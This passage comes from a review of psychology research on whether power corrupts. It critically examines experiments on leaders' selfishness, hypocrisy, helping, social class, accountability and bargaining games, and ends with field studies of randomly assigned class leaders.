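In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues tested whether leaders would break a norm they had endorsed. Before assigning roles, they asked participants what a responsible leader should choose. About 81 percent chose the default, 16 percent the generous division and 3 percent the selfish one. The researchers announced these results to everyone. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five, starting with one follower and three options. Of these leaders, 72 chosen at random gained two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third, while the other 96 kept one follower and three options. Leaders earned $59 on average, and the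 highest earner made $98.

Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish division. Among those who said this, 81 percent of the leaders who then gained power made a selfish choice at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of those whose power stayed the same. The difference is 27 percentage points (95 percent interval, about 14 to 41). The researchers chose at random who gained power, so selection can't explain the difference.

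However, more than half of the leaders with the least power also broke the norm they had endorsed. Every leader had complete control over someone's pay, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having any power at all from ordinary selfishness.

### A weaker conscience or a bigger temptation

Bendahan and colleagues suggest that power reduces the psychological cost of breaking a norm. They express a leader's satisfaction as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

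U = L + l·x − c(p) · max(x − n, 0)

Here x is how far the leader tilts the division toward herself, L is the amount she starts with, l is what she gains from each unit of tilt, and n is the largest tilt that the norm accepts. The guilt she feels for each unit beyond n is c(p), which the researchers assume falls as her power, p, rises. She goes beyond the norm only if l is greater than c(p). If each further unit earns her 5 points but the guilt bothers her as much as losing 6 points would, she stops at the norm. If more power reduces the guilt to the equivalent of 4 points, she takes as much as she can.

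The researchers measured choices but did not measure guilt, and leaders whose consciences hadn't changed could have made the same choices. Suppose breaking the norm bothers a leader as much as losing 100 points, no matter how many extra points she takes. She would turn down an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150, so adding the very selfish option would make her choose selfishly without making her any less moral. The longer list also had two selfish options out of four, compared with one out of three on the shorter list, so even leaders who picked at random would have made more selfish choices from the longer list.

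The second experiment fits the temptation account fairly well. The estimated chance that a leader in the high-power group would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20 percent at the start and 25 percent after the extra followers arrived, a rise that could be due to chance. It then rose to 39 percent when the very selfish option became available. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent.

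Adding followers is a better test because it did not increase what a leader could gain from the ordinary selfish choice. But it did spread the harm, so that each follower's loss fell from 60 points with one follower to 20 with three, and people may feel less guilty about taking a little from many. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to leaders who raid public funds, where each taxpayer loses little.

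They propose a cleaner test, in which a leader gains power over other people while her options toward one follower stay the same. If she began to treat that follower worse, a bigger temptation could not explain it. Followers lose the money either way, but a leader who gave in to a bigger temptation should behave better once it is removed, while one whose conscience has weakened may not.

### Honesty and testosterone

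Several weeks before the second experiment, participants had completed a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power.

This conflicts with *Does power corrupt or enable?*, in which feeling powerful was associated with more self-interest only in people with a weak moral identity. It also fits poorly with Guinote's theory that power magnifies existing goals. If that were true, power should have widened the gap between honest and dishonest leaders. However, only 72 leaders gained power, and detecting a difference between two effects takes many more people than detecting either effect alone. Honesty could have given moderate protection that the experiment was too small to detect.

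The researchers also measured testosterone in the participants' saliva. Gaining power made leaders more selfish whether their testosterone was low or high, but the effect was more than twice as large at one standard deviation above the average as at one below. Men had over five times as much testosterone as women, so the high-testosterone leaders were mostly men. The researchers adjusted for sex, but its effect is hard to separate from that of testosterone in a sample of this size. They also measured testosterone without altering it, so the larger effect may be due to something that accompanies high testosterone. Mead (2018) built on this result and proposed that narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement, links power to corruption.

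### Repeating the experiment with moral dilemmas

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used the same division task with students at another European university and analyzed the choices of 149 leaders. The table compares the share who chose selfishly with the estimates from the first Swiss experiment.

| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
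|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Leaders again chose selfishly more often from the longer list (51 percent) than from the shorter one (25 percent), but extra followers made no clear difference (36 percent with three followers and 39 percent with one). The lack of a clear follower effect weakens the case that power erodes conscience, because a bigger temptation could not explain the original effect of extra followers. The individual choices also suggest that temptation explains the effect of the longer list. About the same share of leaders took the ordinary selfish option from the longer list as from the shorter one (29 and 25 percent), and another 22 percent took the bigger prize, which only the longer list offered.

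These percentages come from the number of leaders who made each choice. For their main analysis, Giurge and colleagues used a selfishness scale that gave 1 to the default, 2 to the generous choice, and 3 and 4 to the selfish ones, so it counted a generous leader as more selfish than one who kept the default. The effect of the longer list was also no longer statistically significant when they included leaders from sessions too small to guarantee anonymity. Giurge and colleagues suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell who their followers are.

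Before dividing the money, leaders considered three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. They then ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. People who emphasize justice and the general welfare score higher on this test. Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, roughly half a standard deviation, although the dilemmas had nothing to do with their power in the experiment.

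The test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which ranks concern for the wishes of family and colleagues, and respect for the law, below abstract principle, so someone can score lower without being more selfish. Leaders with three followers also tended to be in larger sessions, which may have affected their answers. Giurge and colleagues found some evidence that less principled reasoning led to more selfish choices, but they call it only suggestive, and the link disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

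In a bargaining study by Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), more power made people more self-interested, but less so when the other person was entirely powerless. People may see someone with a little power as an opponent and someone with none as their responsibility. If this pattern held outside the laboratory, people with no power would sometimes be treated better than people with a little.

### Whether dominant people cheat more

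A study can find that powerful people cheat more even if power has no effect on honesty. Suppose that, whatever their position, 30 percent of dominant people and 10 percent of everyone else cheat on their expenses. If 60 percent of bosses are dominant but only 20 percent of their staff are, then 22 percent of bosses and 14 percent of staff will cheat, even though promotion made no one more likely to do so.

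In *Cheating at the Top* (2021), Kim and Guinote tested this explanation in five studies with 1,366 people. They compared dominance as a personality trait with power and with how much prestige people felt they had. Their measures included whether people cheated on tasks where cheating benefited them, how readily they excused wrongdoing, and whether they broke Covid-19 rules. Dominance predicted dishonesty more consistently than power did, and it helped explain the link between power and dishonesty. In a later article for general readers, Kim and Guinote suggest that leaders may often behave unethically because of the kind of people we like and choose as leaders.

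This is evidence for a selection effect, but it doesn't rule out that power also changes people. Dominance can't explain why randomly chosen leaders in the Swiss experiments became more selfish when they gained more options. Years in charge might also make a person more dominant. If so, adjusting for dominance would remove part of the effect of power along with the effect of personality.

The effect of power on lying may also depend on who benefits. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky, in which power made people more likely to lie for their own benefit and less likely to lie for someone else's. Lamprinakos, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, lists studies that link feeling powerful to lying, infidelity and cheating for money, and others that link power to diligence and forgiveness. The claim that power makes people dishonest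 is therefore too simple, even as a summary of the experiments that support it.

### Hypocrisy and the Stapel inquiry

People are hypocrites if they condemn behavior in others that they allow themselves, like politicians who broke the Covid rules they had imposed. The best-known study of power and hypocrisy is *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, which Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky published in 2010. In one of its five experiments, people recalled having or lacking power. Some then judged how acceptable it was to overstate travel expenses, while others rolled dice in private and received lottery tickets based on the result they reported. People who recalled having power condemned overstating expenses more strongly but also reported higher rolls, which suggests that more of them lied.

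Different people made the judgments and rolled the dice, so the experiment did not show that any individual was a hypocrite. In the other experiments, people judged acts such as speeding when late for an appointment, committed either by themselves or by someone else. Powerful participants were more lenient toward themselves than toward others, but only when they had gained their power legitimately. When they felt their power was undeserved, they judged themselves more harshly than they judged others.

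In 2011 Stapel's university suspended him for inventing data. The Dutch committees that investigated him reported in 2012 that they had established fraud in 55 of his publications. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* was not one of them, and the journal has not retracted it, but its result could still be wrong. The committees also criticized a wider research culture in which psychologists repeated experiments with small changes until they got the result they wanted and left out the failures. Honest researchers can produce false results that way, and the experiments in this paper were small and relied mainly on methods such as recall.

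No large, preregistered replication of the five experiments seems to exist. The closest follow-up may be a 2017 experiment on speeding by Lammers, Galinsky and two colleagues, in which recalling an experience of power made people more tolerant only if the memory came easily.

The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is better evidence of hypocrisy, although they didn't design it to test for it. The same people stated a standard for responsible leaders and then broke it for real money, and those who gained power broke it more often. However, leaders did not judge anyone else's choices, so the experiment can't show whether they would have condemned another leader for doing the same.

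### Helping when others are watching

The meta-analysis of temporary power by Zhu and colleagues found no significant overall effect on prosocial behavior, based on 106 results from 48 papers and 14,871 people. This is evidence against the idea that power generally makes people more selfish, since more selfish people should also help less. A third of the results were unpublished, which makes it less likely that missing studies explain the lack of an effect.

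The experiments behind this average had very different results. Some found that power increased helping a lot, while others found the opposite. Zhu and colleagues tested what might explain these differences. The table shows effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that power increased helping.

| Type of experiment | Results | Effect of power | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
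| Roles or real control | 29 | −0.10 | −0.35 to 0.15 |
| Recall and similar methods | 66 | −0.03 | −0.23 to 0.17 |
| Researchers observed the behavior | 49 | −0.08 | −0.29 to 0.15 |
| Participants reported it themselves | 57 | −0.08 | −0.30 to 0.14 |
| Other people could see the help | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Nobody else could see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to the helper | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
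| The appeal stressed benefits to others | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

The method of creating power made no clear difference, so the weakness of recall tasks doesn't explain the null result. Visibility did make a large difference. In these experiments, power increased helping when others could see it and may have reduced it in private, which suggests that powerful people help partly to look good or because others expect it. Someone who no longer needed a good reputation might then help less, even if becoming powerful had made them appear more generous.

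However, the evidence on visibility is much weaker than it looks in the table. The ten results for visible help come from only four papers. Two of these, one published and one unpublished, appear to report the same two experiments, since both are by authors named Yang and have the same numbers of participants and proportions of women. If so, the analysis counted those experiments twice, and they include some of its largest effects.

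Five of the thirteen results for private help have a different problem. The published list gives each a negative effect but an interval that is mostly or entirely positive, so either the effect or the interval must be wrong. A simple average of the thirteen is about −0.41 with the signs as listed, or about 0.14 if the intervals are right. The same mismatch appears elsewhere in the list, so the overall average is less certain than its interval implies. The idea that powerful people help mainly when others are watching is plausible, but testing it would require a new experiment that randomly assigns both power and whether others are watching.

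The results of the division games and the helping experiments are compatible. Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders increasingly profitable ways to take money from others, while most helping experiments ask people to give up their own time or money. A manager can be as willing as anyone else to donate to a colleague's fundraiser and still pad her bonus once she controls the budget. Together, the results better support the claim that people take more when power lets them than the claim that power makes them less willing to help.

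### Power compared with status

The experiments by Blader and Chen suggested that power makes people less fair and status makes them fairer. Recent work by Britt Hadar and three colleagues suggests the opposite, at least for helping that might damage the helper's reputation. In the first studies of *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, with 824 participants, people in high-power roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help even if it harmed their reputation. In one of these studies, they were also more likely to do so than those in low-power or low-status roles.

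Both sets of results could be right. Status consists of other people's respect, so a respected person has more to lose by doing something unpopular, such as reporting a well-liked colleague for bullying. A person with power can risk the disapproval. Hadar and her colleagues studied helpful acts that could harm the helper's reputation, which status should discourage. Blader and Chen measured fair treatment, which usually earns respect. Power may therefore free people from other people's opinions, whether they then behave better or worse.

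Hadar and her colleagues also found in a study of 150 people that those who felt more powerful gave more in an anonymous division of resources, while those who felt they had higher status gave less. This is some evidence against the idea that powerful people help only when others can see, but the result is only a correlation, and generous people may feel more powerful for other reasons. In a sample of 1,135, people with higher status on Twitter were slower to speak up for others.

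*Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (Cai and Yang, 2025) also links power to more helping. In an experiment with 199 people, those who held power felt more grateful than those who lacked it, and gratitude increased reciprocal helping. Returning a favor is a narrower kind of generosity than helping someone who has done nothing for you. Because the comparison was with people who lacked power, the difference may come from powerlessness.

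### Why wealth studies are not power studies

Researchers often cite studies of wealthy people as evidence about power. Bendahan and colleagues, for example, cite work by Paul Piff and others on social class to support their prediction that powerful leaders would be more corrupt. They reason that receiving power also raises a person's status.

The inference from class to power is weak, partly because people can be rich without having power over anyone. Class differences also usually begin in childhood and come with different schools, neighbors and worries about money, so a study that compares rich and poor adults can't show what happens when a person gains power. Nor does a difference in giving necessarily reflect a difference in concern, since giving away $20 is easy for a surgeon but may leave a cleaner short of food.

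The best-known research on social class is a 2012 paper by Piff and four colleagues, *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior*. It reported seven studies, including the pedestrian-crossing study that Keltner described on the radio. In another, observers at a junction found that drivers of more expensive cars cut off other cars more often. In the laboratory, people who had compared themselves with the poorest members of society took more candy from a jar they believed was for children.

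In 2023 Minah Jung and three colleagues published replications of both traffic studies with larger samples, and did not find that drivers of more expensive cars behaved worse. In a 2021 experiment, James Andreoni and two colleagues deliberately delivered envelopes to the wrong homes. Rich households were substantially more likely than poor ones to return them. This doesn't show that the rich are more honest, because returning an envelope takes time and attention, which people with money problems may have less of. But both results are evidence against the claim that wealth generally makes people behave worse.

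Research on whether social class affects how well people read emotions has also produced mixed results. Michael Kraus, Stéphane Côté and Keltner reported in 2010 that people of lower social class judged other people's emotions more accurately. They argued that people with fewer resources depend more on others and so pay closer attention to them, much as Fiske argued about people with less power. Deveney and colleagues (2018) tested this in much larger samples and did not find the same advantage. These studies measured how accurately people read emotions rather than how kindly they treat others.

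The largest body of evidence on class and helping points slightly in the opposite direction from Piff's work. In *Social class and prosociality* (2025), Wu and colleagues pooled 1,106 effects from 471 studies with about 2.3 million people in 60 societies. People of higher class were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065 (interval 0.055 to 0.075), so class accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in prosociality. The analysis also covers helping rather than cheating, so it doesn't directly test Piff's claim.

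Even this small advantage may largely reflect how researchers measured helping. *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality* gives a correlation of 0.104 for helpful behavior that people reported about themselves or others, but only 0.016 for behavior that researchers observed, which is compatible with no relationship. Richer people may exaggerate their generosity more. They may also have more chances to give and volunteer in daily life than in a laboratory, where everyone has the same small sum to share. The correlation was also stronger for public helping (0.065) than for private helping (0.016), so wealthy people may be more generous mainly in public.

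## What makes the effects of power better or worse

Leaders who have the same power and face the same choice often treat their followers very differently. Sturm and Antonakis observe that power usually makes people feel entitled, but that its consequences are not always predictably bad. Psychologists have therefore looked for moderators, conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of power. The main candidates are leaders' values, whether they feel responsible for others or have to answer to anyone, how secure and respected they are, and how much they depend on the people below them.

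### Why moderators are hard to establish

Suppose researchers give power to half of 200 volunteers, and it lowers their generosity by 0.4 standard deviations. They have about an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Suppose instead that power has this effect only on the selfish half of the sample and none on the kind half. To detect this moderator, the researchers have to compare the effect in selfish people with the effect in kind people, each estimated from only 100 people. Their chance of success falls to about 29 percent, and they would need almost 800 volunteers to raise it to 80 percent.

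Such weak tests also produce a high proportion of false discoveries. If psychologists test 100 possible moderators in samples of 200 people, and 20 of these moderators are real, they will detect about six of the 20, while about four of the other 80 will reach statistical significance by chance. About four in ten of the discoveries will be false, even if the psychologists report every result. The proportion will be higher if a team measures many personality traits and reports only the ones that seem to matter.

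*Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online review of this research, adds that the samples are usually small and come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations. Most of the findings below are therefore plausible suggestions until much larger studies replicate them.

### The person's values

People with a communal orientation help a friend because the friend needs help, while people with an exchange orientation keep closer track of who owes what to whom. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh predicted in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001) that power would make communal people think of their responsibilities and exchange-oriented people think of their own interests.

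Three experiments used reminders of power, one through words related to power and the other two through cues in the room. Students sat either in a professor's chair behind the desk or in the visitor's chair. In one experiment, they then chose which exercises to do themselves, leaving the rest for another participant. Among students in the professor's chair, communal students took on more of the work, while exchange-oriented students left more of it to the other person.

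Students in both chairs had the same control over the other participant's workload, so the experiment tested the effect of being reminded of power rather than of having it. The effects of such subtle cues have often failed to replicate, and nobody seems to have published a large preregistered replication of this experiment.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues tested a similar idea by measuring moral identity, or how important being caring, fair and generous is to people's sense of themselves. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, the researchers told 102 students that they shared a pool of 500 points with other people and could each take up to ten. Every point improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody would win anything. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their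 moral identity. Among those who had recalled having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

The researchers think this happened because power made students with a strong moral identity more aware of how their choices would affect others, and made the rest less aware. In their survey of 173 working adults, assertive people were less likely than unassertive people to say they had cheated their employer if they had a strong moral identity, and more likely if they had a weak one.

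It's odd that moral identity made no difference among students who had written about an ordinary day. If people who care about fairness generally take less, they should have taken at least somewhat less even without the reminder of power. Taking fewer points was also partly in a student's own interest, because an empty pool would have canceled the lottery. With only about 50 students in each recall condition, the experiment was much too small to measure precisely how moral identity changes the effect of power.

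The small experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is still the best evidence against the idea that character protects people from the effects of power, because honesty did not clearly protect leaders as they gained power. Research on romantic couples offers some support for the importance of values. Two studies tracked daily changes in power and again found that more power was associated with worse perspective-taking mainly in self-focused people.

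A person's values probably influence how they use power, which is the weak form of the idea that power reveals character. There is much less evidence for the strong form, that power makes good people better.

### Responsibility

Tost argues that feeling powerful can make people feel responsible, but can also bring to mind a general association between power and taking charge. A manager who has thought about how her staff depend on their pay may respond more to their needs, while one who has only been reminded that she is the boss may become more assertive. If Tost is right, experiments that use recall tasks and word puzzles to make participants feel powerful will mostly show the assertiveness, because nobody in them depends on the participant.

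Tost supports her argument with an experiment she ran with Hana Johnson, in which giving people a position of power and making them feel powerful had different effects on their behavior. She and Johnson developed the argument in *The prosocial side of power* (2019), which proposes that formal power over subordinates can make people feel responsible for them.

Feeling responsible for subordinates probably makes powerful people more attentive to them only if they know who those subordinates are. The head of a small clinic knows that cutting the Tuesday shift will leave one nurse without childcare, while a minister who cuts the same hours across 300 clinics sees only a budget figure. The email experiments by Overbeck and Park are consistent with this. Powerful participants lost some of their advantage in telling people apart when they were responsible to the organization instead of its members.

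How people use power also depends on their goals. People who are cooperating use it partly to get a good result for both sides, while those who are competing use it more to gain at the other's expense, according to *Power Use in Cooperative and Competitive Settings* by van Knippenberg, van Knippenberg and Wilke. For example, a coach and a boxing promoter might have equal control over an athlete's career, but only the coach clearly benefits when the athlete does well.

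A leader can feel responsible for people and be sincerely devoted to what he thinks they need, yet ignore what they say they want. Researchers can't distinguish this kind of paternalistic leader from a responsive one if their experiment measures only generosity.

### Accountability

A person is accountable if she expects to have to justify her conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Rus, van Knippenberg and Wisse, in *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (2012), reported that powerful leaders behaved less selfishly when they were accountable, and that accountability made less difference to leaders with little power. One possible explanation is that powerful people behave badly partly because they can get away with it. Another is that leaders with little power have fewer opportunities to be selfish.

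In *Masters of the universe* (2013), Pitesa and Thau studied power under moral hazard, where one person takes a risk and someone else bears the loss. Suppose a fund manager can put a client's $1,000 into a safe investment that earns $50, or into a gamble that is equally likely to gain or lose $300. She keeps 10 percent of any gain and pays nothing toward a loss. The safe investment earns her $5 and the client $45. On average, the gamble earns her $15 and loses the client $15.

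Pitesa and Thau found that power made people more likely to serve themselves when taking risks on someone else's behalf, and that making them accountable for how they decided reduced this effect. Suppose an employee takes a self-serving gamble with even odds. If her employer looks only at results, she will look brilliant half the time. If she has to explain how she reached the decision, she will struggle to justify it whether it succeeds or fails.

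People with less power can sometimes punish those with more. In the power-to-take game, one player claims a share of another's money, and the other can respond by destroying some of that money. Players who took more than they thought fair felt more shame and guilt, particularly if the other player punished them, and they then claimed less. But players disagreed widely about what was fair, and those who considered themselves fair did not necessarily take less. Punishment may therefore do little to change someone who takes a lot and sees nothing wrong with it.

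The effect of accountability also depends on what the person enforcing it wants. A prison officer who answers to a brutal warden, for example, has a reason to treat prisoners badly. Because these experiments measured conduct while someone was checking, they can't show whether accountability made people care more about others or only discouraged them from acting selfishly.

### Insecurity, legitimacy and competence

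People with unstable power tend to be more vigilant and to use their power more harshly, according to the research Guinote reviewed. In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009), Fast and Chen reported four studies in which power was associated with aggression among people who felt incompetent in the area where they had power.

Of the four studies, two measured the power people had at work, one had people recall experiences with power, and one assigned power in the laboratory. Fast and Chen propose that people expect someone in charge to be competent, so a boss who feels incompetent feels threatened and lashes out.

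If bosses become aggressive because they feel incompetent, making them feel better about themselves should reduce the aggression, and in two of the studies it did. The British Psychological Society describes one in which people with real positions of power wrote about a time when they had been incompetent. They then described themselves as highly aggressive, unless they had also written about a value that mattered to them. Fast and Chen say this may be why flattery works so well on an insecure boss. However, a boss who hears only praise is less likely to find out what he is doing wrong.

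This result is more convincing than most in this area because the studies used several methods. But self-reported aggression is weak evidence of how people treat others, all four studies come from the same paper, and there seems to be no large preregistered replication.

The evidence is mixed on whether people behave better when their power seems legitimate. One simple test is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games*, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) used this game to examine what happens when the sum is larger than the $10 or less that was then typical.

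INOMICS, an economics website, describes a version of the ultimatum game in which the players who scored higher on a current events quiz became proposers. They offered substantially less than proposers chosen at random. Earning the role may have made them feel entitled to more, which would fit Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky's finding that people with legitimate power were more lenient toward themselves. But they may also have expected responders to accept less from someone who had earned the role. Responders did accept lower offers when the sum was $10, though they refused low offers significantly more often when it was $100. The quiz could also have selected people who were already inclined to offer less.

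Stability and legitimacy seem to reduce different problems. A leader who feels secure in his position has less reason to lash out, but one who believes he deserves the position may feel free to keep more for himself.

### Power without respect

Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, proposed that people in low-status roles resent the lack of respect and that power lets them act on this resentment. They told 213 students they would work for a virtual company with a partner they wouldn't meet. Some students became the "Idea Producer," a role that other students supposedly admired. Others became the "Worker," a role that other students supposedly looked down on, and which involved checking for typos and other menial tasks.

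Every student then chose tasks that the partner had to do to qualify for a $50 prize draw. In the low-power condition, the partner could retaliate by removing the student from the draw, while in the high-power condition the partner had no way to retaliate. Five of the ten tasks were demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times. The other five, such as telling a joke or doing push-ups, were not especially demeaning.

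Students with high power and low status chose an average of 1.12 demeaning tasks, compared with 0.67 among those with high power and high status, a difference of 0.45 (95 percent interval from about 0.04 to 0.86). Among students with low power, status made no clear difference. The interaction between power and status was significant, but not by much (p = 0.03).

Some aspects of the design make this hard to interpret. Students in the low-status role always had a partner in the high-status role, and vice versa, so the powerful Workers may have wanted to humiliate their partner out of envy for the better job, without feeling disrespected in general. Even these students chose only about one of the five demeaning tasks, and one of those was counting backwards from 500 in sevens, which is more tedious than cruel.

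The same researchers, with Eric Anicich of Columbia University, later extended the idea to conflict at work, so this later work isn't an independent replication. They concluded that managers should avoid creating jobs that give people a lot of power over others but little status (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2016). This is sensible advice even if the effect is small, because treating a reimbursement clerk with respect takes little effort.

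Fast and colleagues suggest that a lack of respect may help explain why American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and why guards did so in the Stanford prison experiment. Nobody measured how respected the soldiers or guards felt, and the Stanford researchers had encouraged their guards to be tough. The prize-draw experiment shows at most that disrespect can make powerful people somewhat more demeaning, not that it can lead them to torture.

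### Depending on the other person

Social distance theory predicts that people treat others worse the less they need them. Bargaining games are a good way to test this because researchers can vary how much one player needs the other's cooperation by changing a single number.

*Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* introduced a version of the ultimatum game in which a refusal destroys only part of the money. An allocator with $10 might offer the recipient $2 and keep $8. In the standard game, a refusal leaves both with nothing. If 90 percent of the money survives a refusal, the allocator still gets $7.20 and the recipient $1.80. If all of it survives, refusing changes nothing, so the recipient is powerless. The last column of the table gives the allocator's average earnings if half of all recipients refused the $2.

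| Money that survives a refusal | Allocator gets after a refusal | Recipient gets after a refusal | Allocator's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard game) | $0 | $0 | $4.00 |
| 50% | $4.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| 90% | $7.20 | $1.80 | $7.60 |
| All (recipient is powerless) | $8.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |

An allocator who offers an even split earns $5, since nearly everyone accepts it. In the standard game, this earns more than offering $2, so even a completely selfish allocator has a reason to be fair. In the other three versions, offering $2 earns more, and the advantage grows as the recipient loses power. A purely strategic allocator should therefore treat a powerless recipient worst.

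*Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf et al., 2008) used a modified ultimatum game to test whether people behave this way. As the balance of power shifted toward the allocators, they offered less, as the strategic account predicts. But when recipients had no power at all, allocators offered more.

Money can't explain that increase, so something else must change when the recipient loses the last of her power. In the table, the step from 90 percent to 100 percent changes the allocator's average earnings by only 40 cents, and it makes a low offer slightly more attractive.

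Handgraaf and colleagues propose that allocators treat a recipient with a little power as an opponent and consider how little she will accept, but consider what would be right when she is powerless, because there is nothing to negotiate. In their experiments, allocators felt more socially responsible toward powerless recipients, and this feeling statistically accounted for the higher offers. The evidence that the feeling caused the higher offers is weaker, since the researchers measured it instead of assigning it, and people who have decided to be generous may also say that they feel responsible.

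For example, a landlord who wants to renovate a flat may hire a lawyer and offer as little as possible if the tenant can delay the work for a month by complaining to the council. If the tenant is elderly, has no lease and doesn't know whom to call, the same landlord may feel that he can't just put her out on the street, though another landlord would.

Recipients did not expect this generosity. They preferred having more power to having less, and especially wanted to avoid having none, because they expected to get more that way. Handgraaf and colleagues treat this as a failure to predict how other people will feel. But a recipient might reasonably prefer a little power even if she understood the results. Suppose every recipient with a little power gets $2, while half of the powerless ones get $5 and half get nothing. The powerless get more on average ($2.50), but each has a 50% chance of getting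 nothing and no way to correct a bad outcome.

Another bargaining experiment gives less reason to expect powerful people to feel responsible for the powerless. Each responder in a group could pay into a common pot to stop the proposer from getting his share. Proposers divided the money more equally when blocking them was easy or moderately difficult than when it was hard or impossible. But they were not noticeably kinder when blocking was impossible than when it was merely hard. They should have been if the responders' powerlessness reliably made them feel responsible. One possible reason is that people feel less responsible for a group than for one individual.

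In dictator games, one player decides how much money to give another, who can't retaliate. Many people still share, and dictators give away about 20 to 30 percent on average. People give more when they don't yet know whether they will be the dictator or the recipient, which suggests that some of the generosity of ordinary people comes from imagining that they could end up in the weaker position.

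Several features of the bargaining experiments make it risky to apply the result to powerful people outside the laboratory:

- **The sums are small.** Giving a powerless stranger an extra $2 costs $2. A factory owner who treats powerless workers fairly may have to give up a large part of his income every year. The experimenter also supplied the money, so the allocators weren't giving up anything they thought of as theirs.
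- **The players are strangers.** An allocator has no reason to hate or fear an anonymous student. Powerless people in real life often belong to groups that the powerful already despise, or that they blame for an earlier conflict. On the other hand, a ruler may also feel more loyalty to his own people than a student feels to a stranger.
- **The decision happens once.** Someone can feel responsible for a stranger for ten minutes without getting tired of it. In the group experiment, responders who found it hard to block the proposer became more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on. If subordinates stop objecting over time, a powerful person also gets fewer reminders that he is treating them badly.
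- **Someone is watching.** The recipient is powerless, but the allocator knows that researchers will see the offer. He is therefore less free of other people's judgment than the design suggests. In some dictator games, people gave less when even the experimenter couldn't find out what each of them had done.

The results still count against the idea that people are kind only to those they need. They also suggest that the relationship between dependence and kindness may not be linear. People are probably worse off when they lose some of their leverage, but when they lose all of it, their treatment seems to depend much more on the person who has power over them.

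### How the conditions compare

The ratings in this table reflect how directly researchers tested each condition, whether the studies involved real power and real stakes, and whether other researchers have found the same result.

| Condition | Direction of its effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Caring values | Power makes people with weak moral values more selfish and may make those with strong ones less so | Weak to moderate. Several studies agree, but most used reminders of power or questionnaires, and honesty gave no clear protection when leaders controlled real pay. |
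| Feeling responsible for particular people | Better treatment and more attention | Weak to moderate. A few experiments support it, but they rarely separate responding to people's needs from listening to their views. |
| Shared goals | Better than competition | Weak. The idea is plausible but has little direct support here. |
| Accountability | Less selfish conduct | Moderate. Separate groups of researchers found it, though it may last only as long as someone is checking. |
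| Unstable power | More vigilant and harsher | Weak to moderate. |
| Power that seems earned | Possibly more entitled | Weak. The proposers who earned their role may have differed from the others or expected less resistance. |
| Feeling incompetent | More aggressive | Moderate at best. Four studies used different methods, but they come from one paper. |
| Lack of respect | More demeaning | Weak. The main experiment found a small effect, and the partner's status changed along with the participant's. |
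| Needing the other person less | Less generous | Moderate. Bargaining experiments agree, and the decisions involve money. |
| Facing someone with no power at all | Sometimes more generous than toward someone with a little | Weak outside the laboratory. The effect may not extend to groups, large stakes or repeated decisions. |

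## What years of real power do to people

Laboratory sessions are too short to show a slow change in what someone cares about, but some evidence covers months, years or decades. The best-designed longer studies involve class monitors and office supervisors, while the evidence about people with great power is mostly observation and testimony. Few of these studies measured care for others.

### Class leaders chosen at random

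In Chinese schools, class leaders help the teacher keep order and collect homework, which gives them a little power over their classmates. In *Learning to Manage and Managing to Learn*, Anderson and Lu (2017) studied the effects of randomly assigning pupils to these posts in a secondary school. The new leaders' exam scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation. They also became more popular as leaders and took the initiative more often. They became less overconfident, the opposite of what one would expect if power simply inflated people's opinions of themselves.

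The pupils in this study were keen to be leaders, whereas many laboratory volunteers may never have wanted power. But none of the main results concerns care for others. The closest is popularity, which a leader can gain by being kind, by doing favors or just by standing at the front of the room.

Researchers have since registered further trials in Chinese schools. *Leadership in early life* covers 2,599 primary school pupils and compares rotating leadership with the usual method of choosing leaders. Its planned outcomes include how many friends and enemies pupils have. In *Types of Class Cadre Positions and Student Popularity*, researchers find two pupils equally suitable for a post and give it to one of them at random. They plan to ask about coercive power and about social distance between leaders and their classmates, so the trial is close to a field test of social distance theory. However,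 how classmates feel about a leader is a separate question from how the leader feels about them. The researchers could easily add a task in which the leaders and the pupils who narrowly missed out divide sweets with a child outside the class.

### Employees before and after promotion

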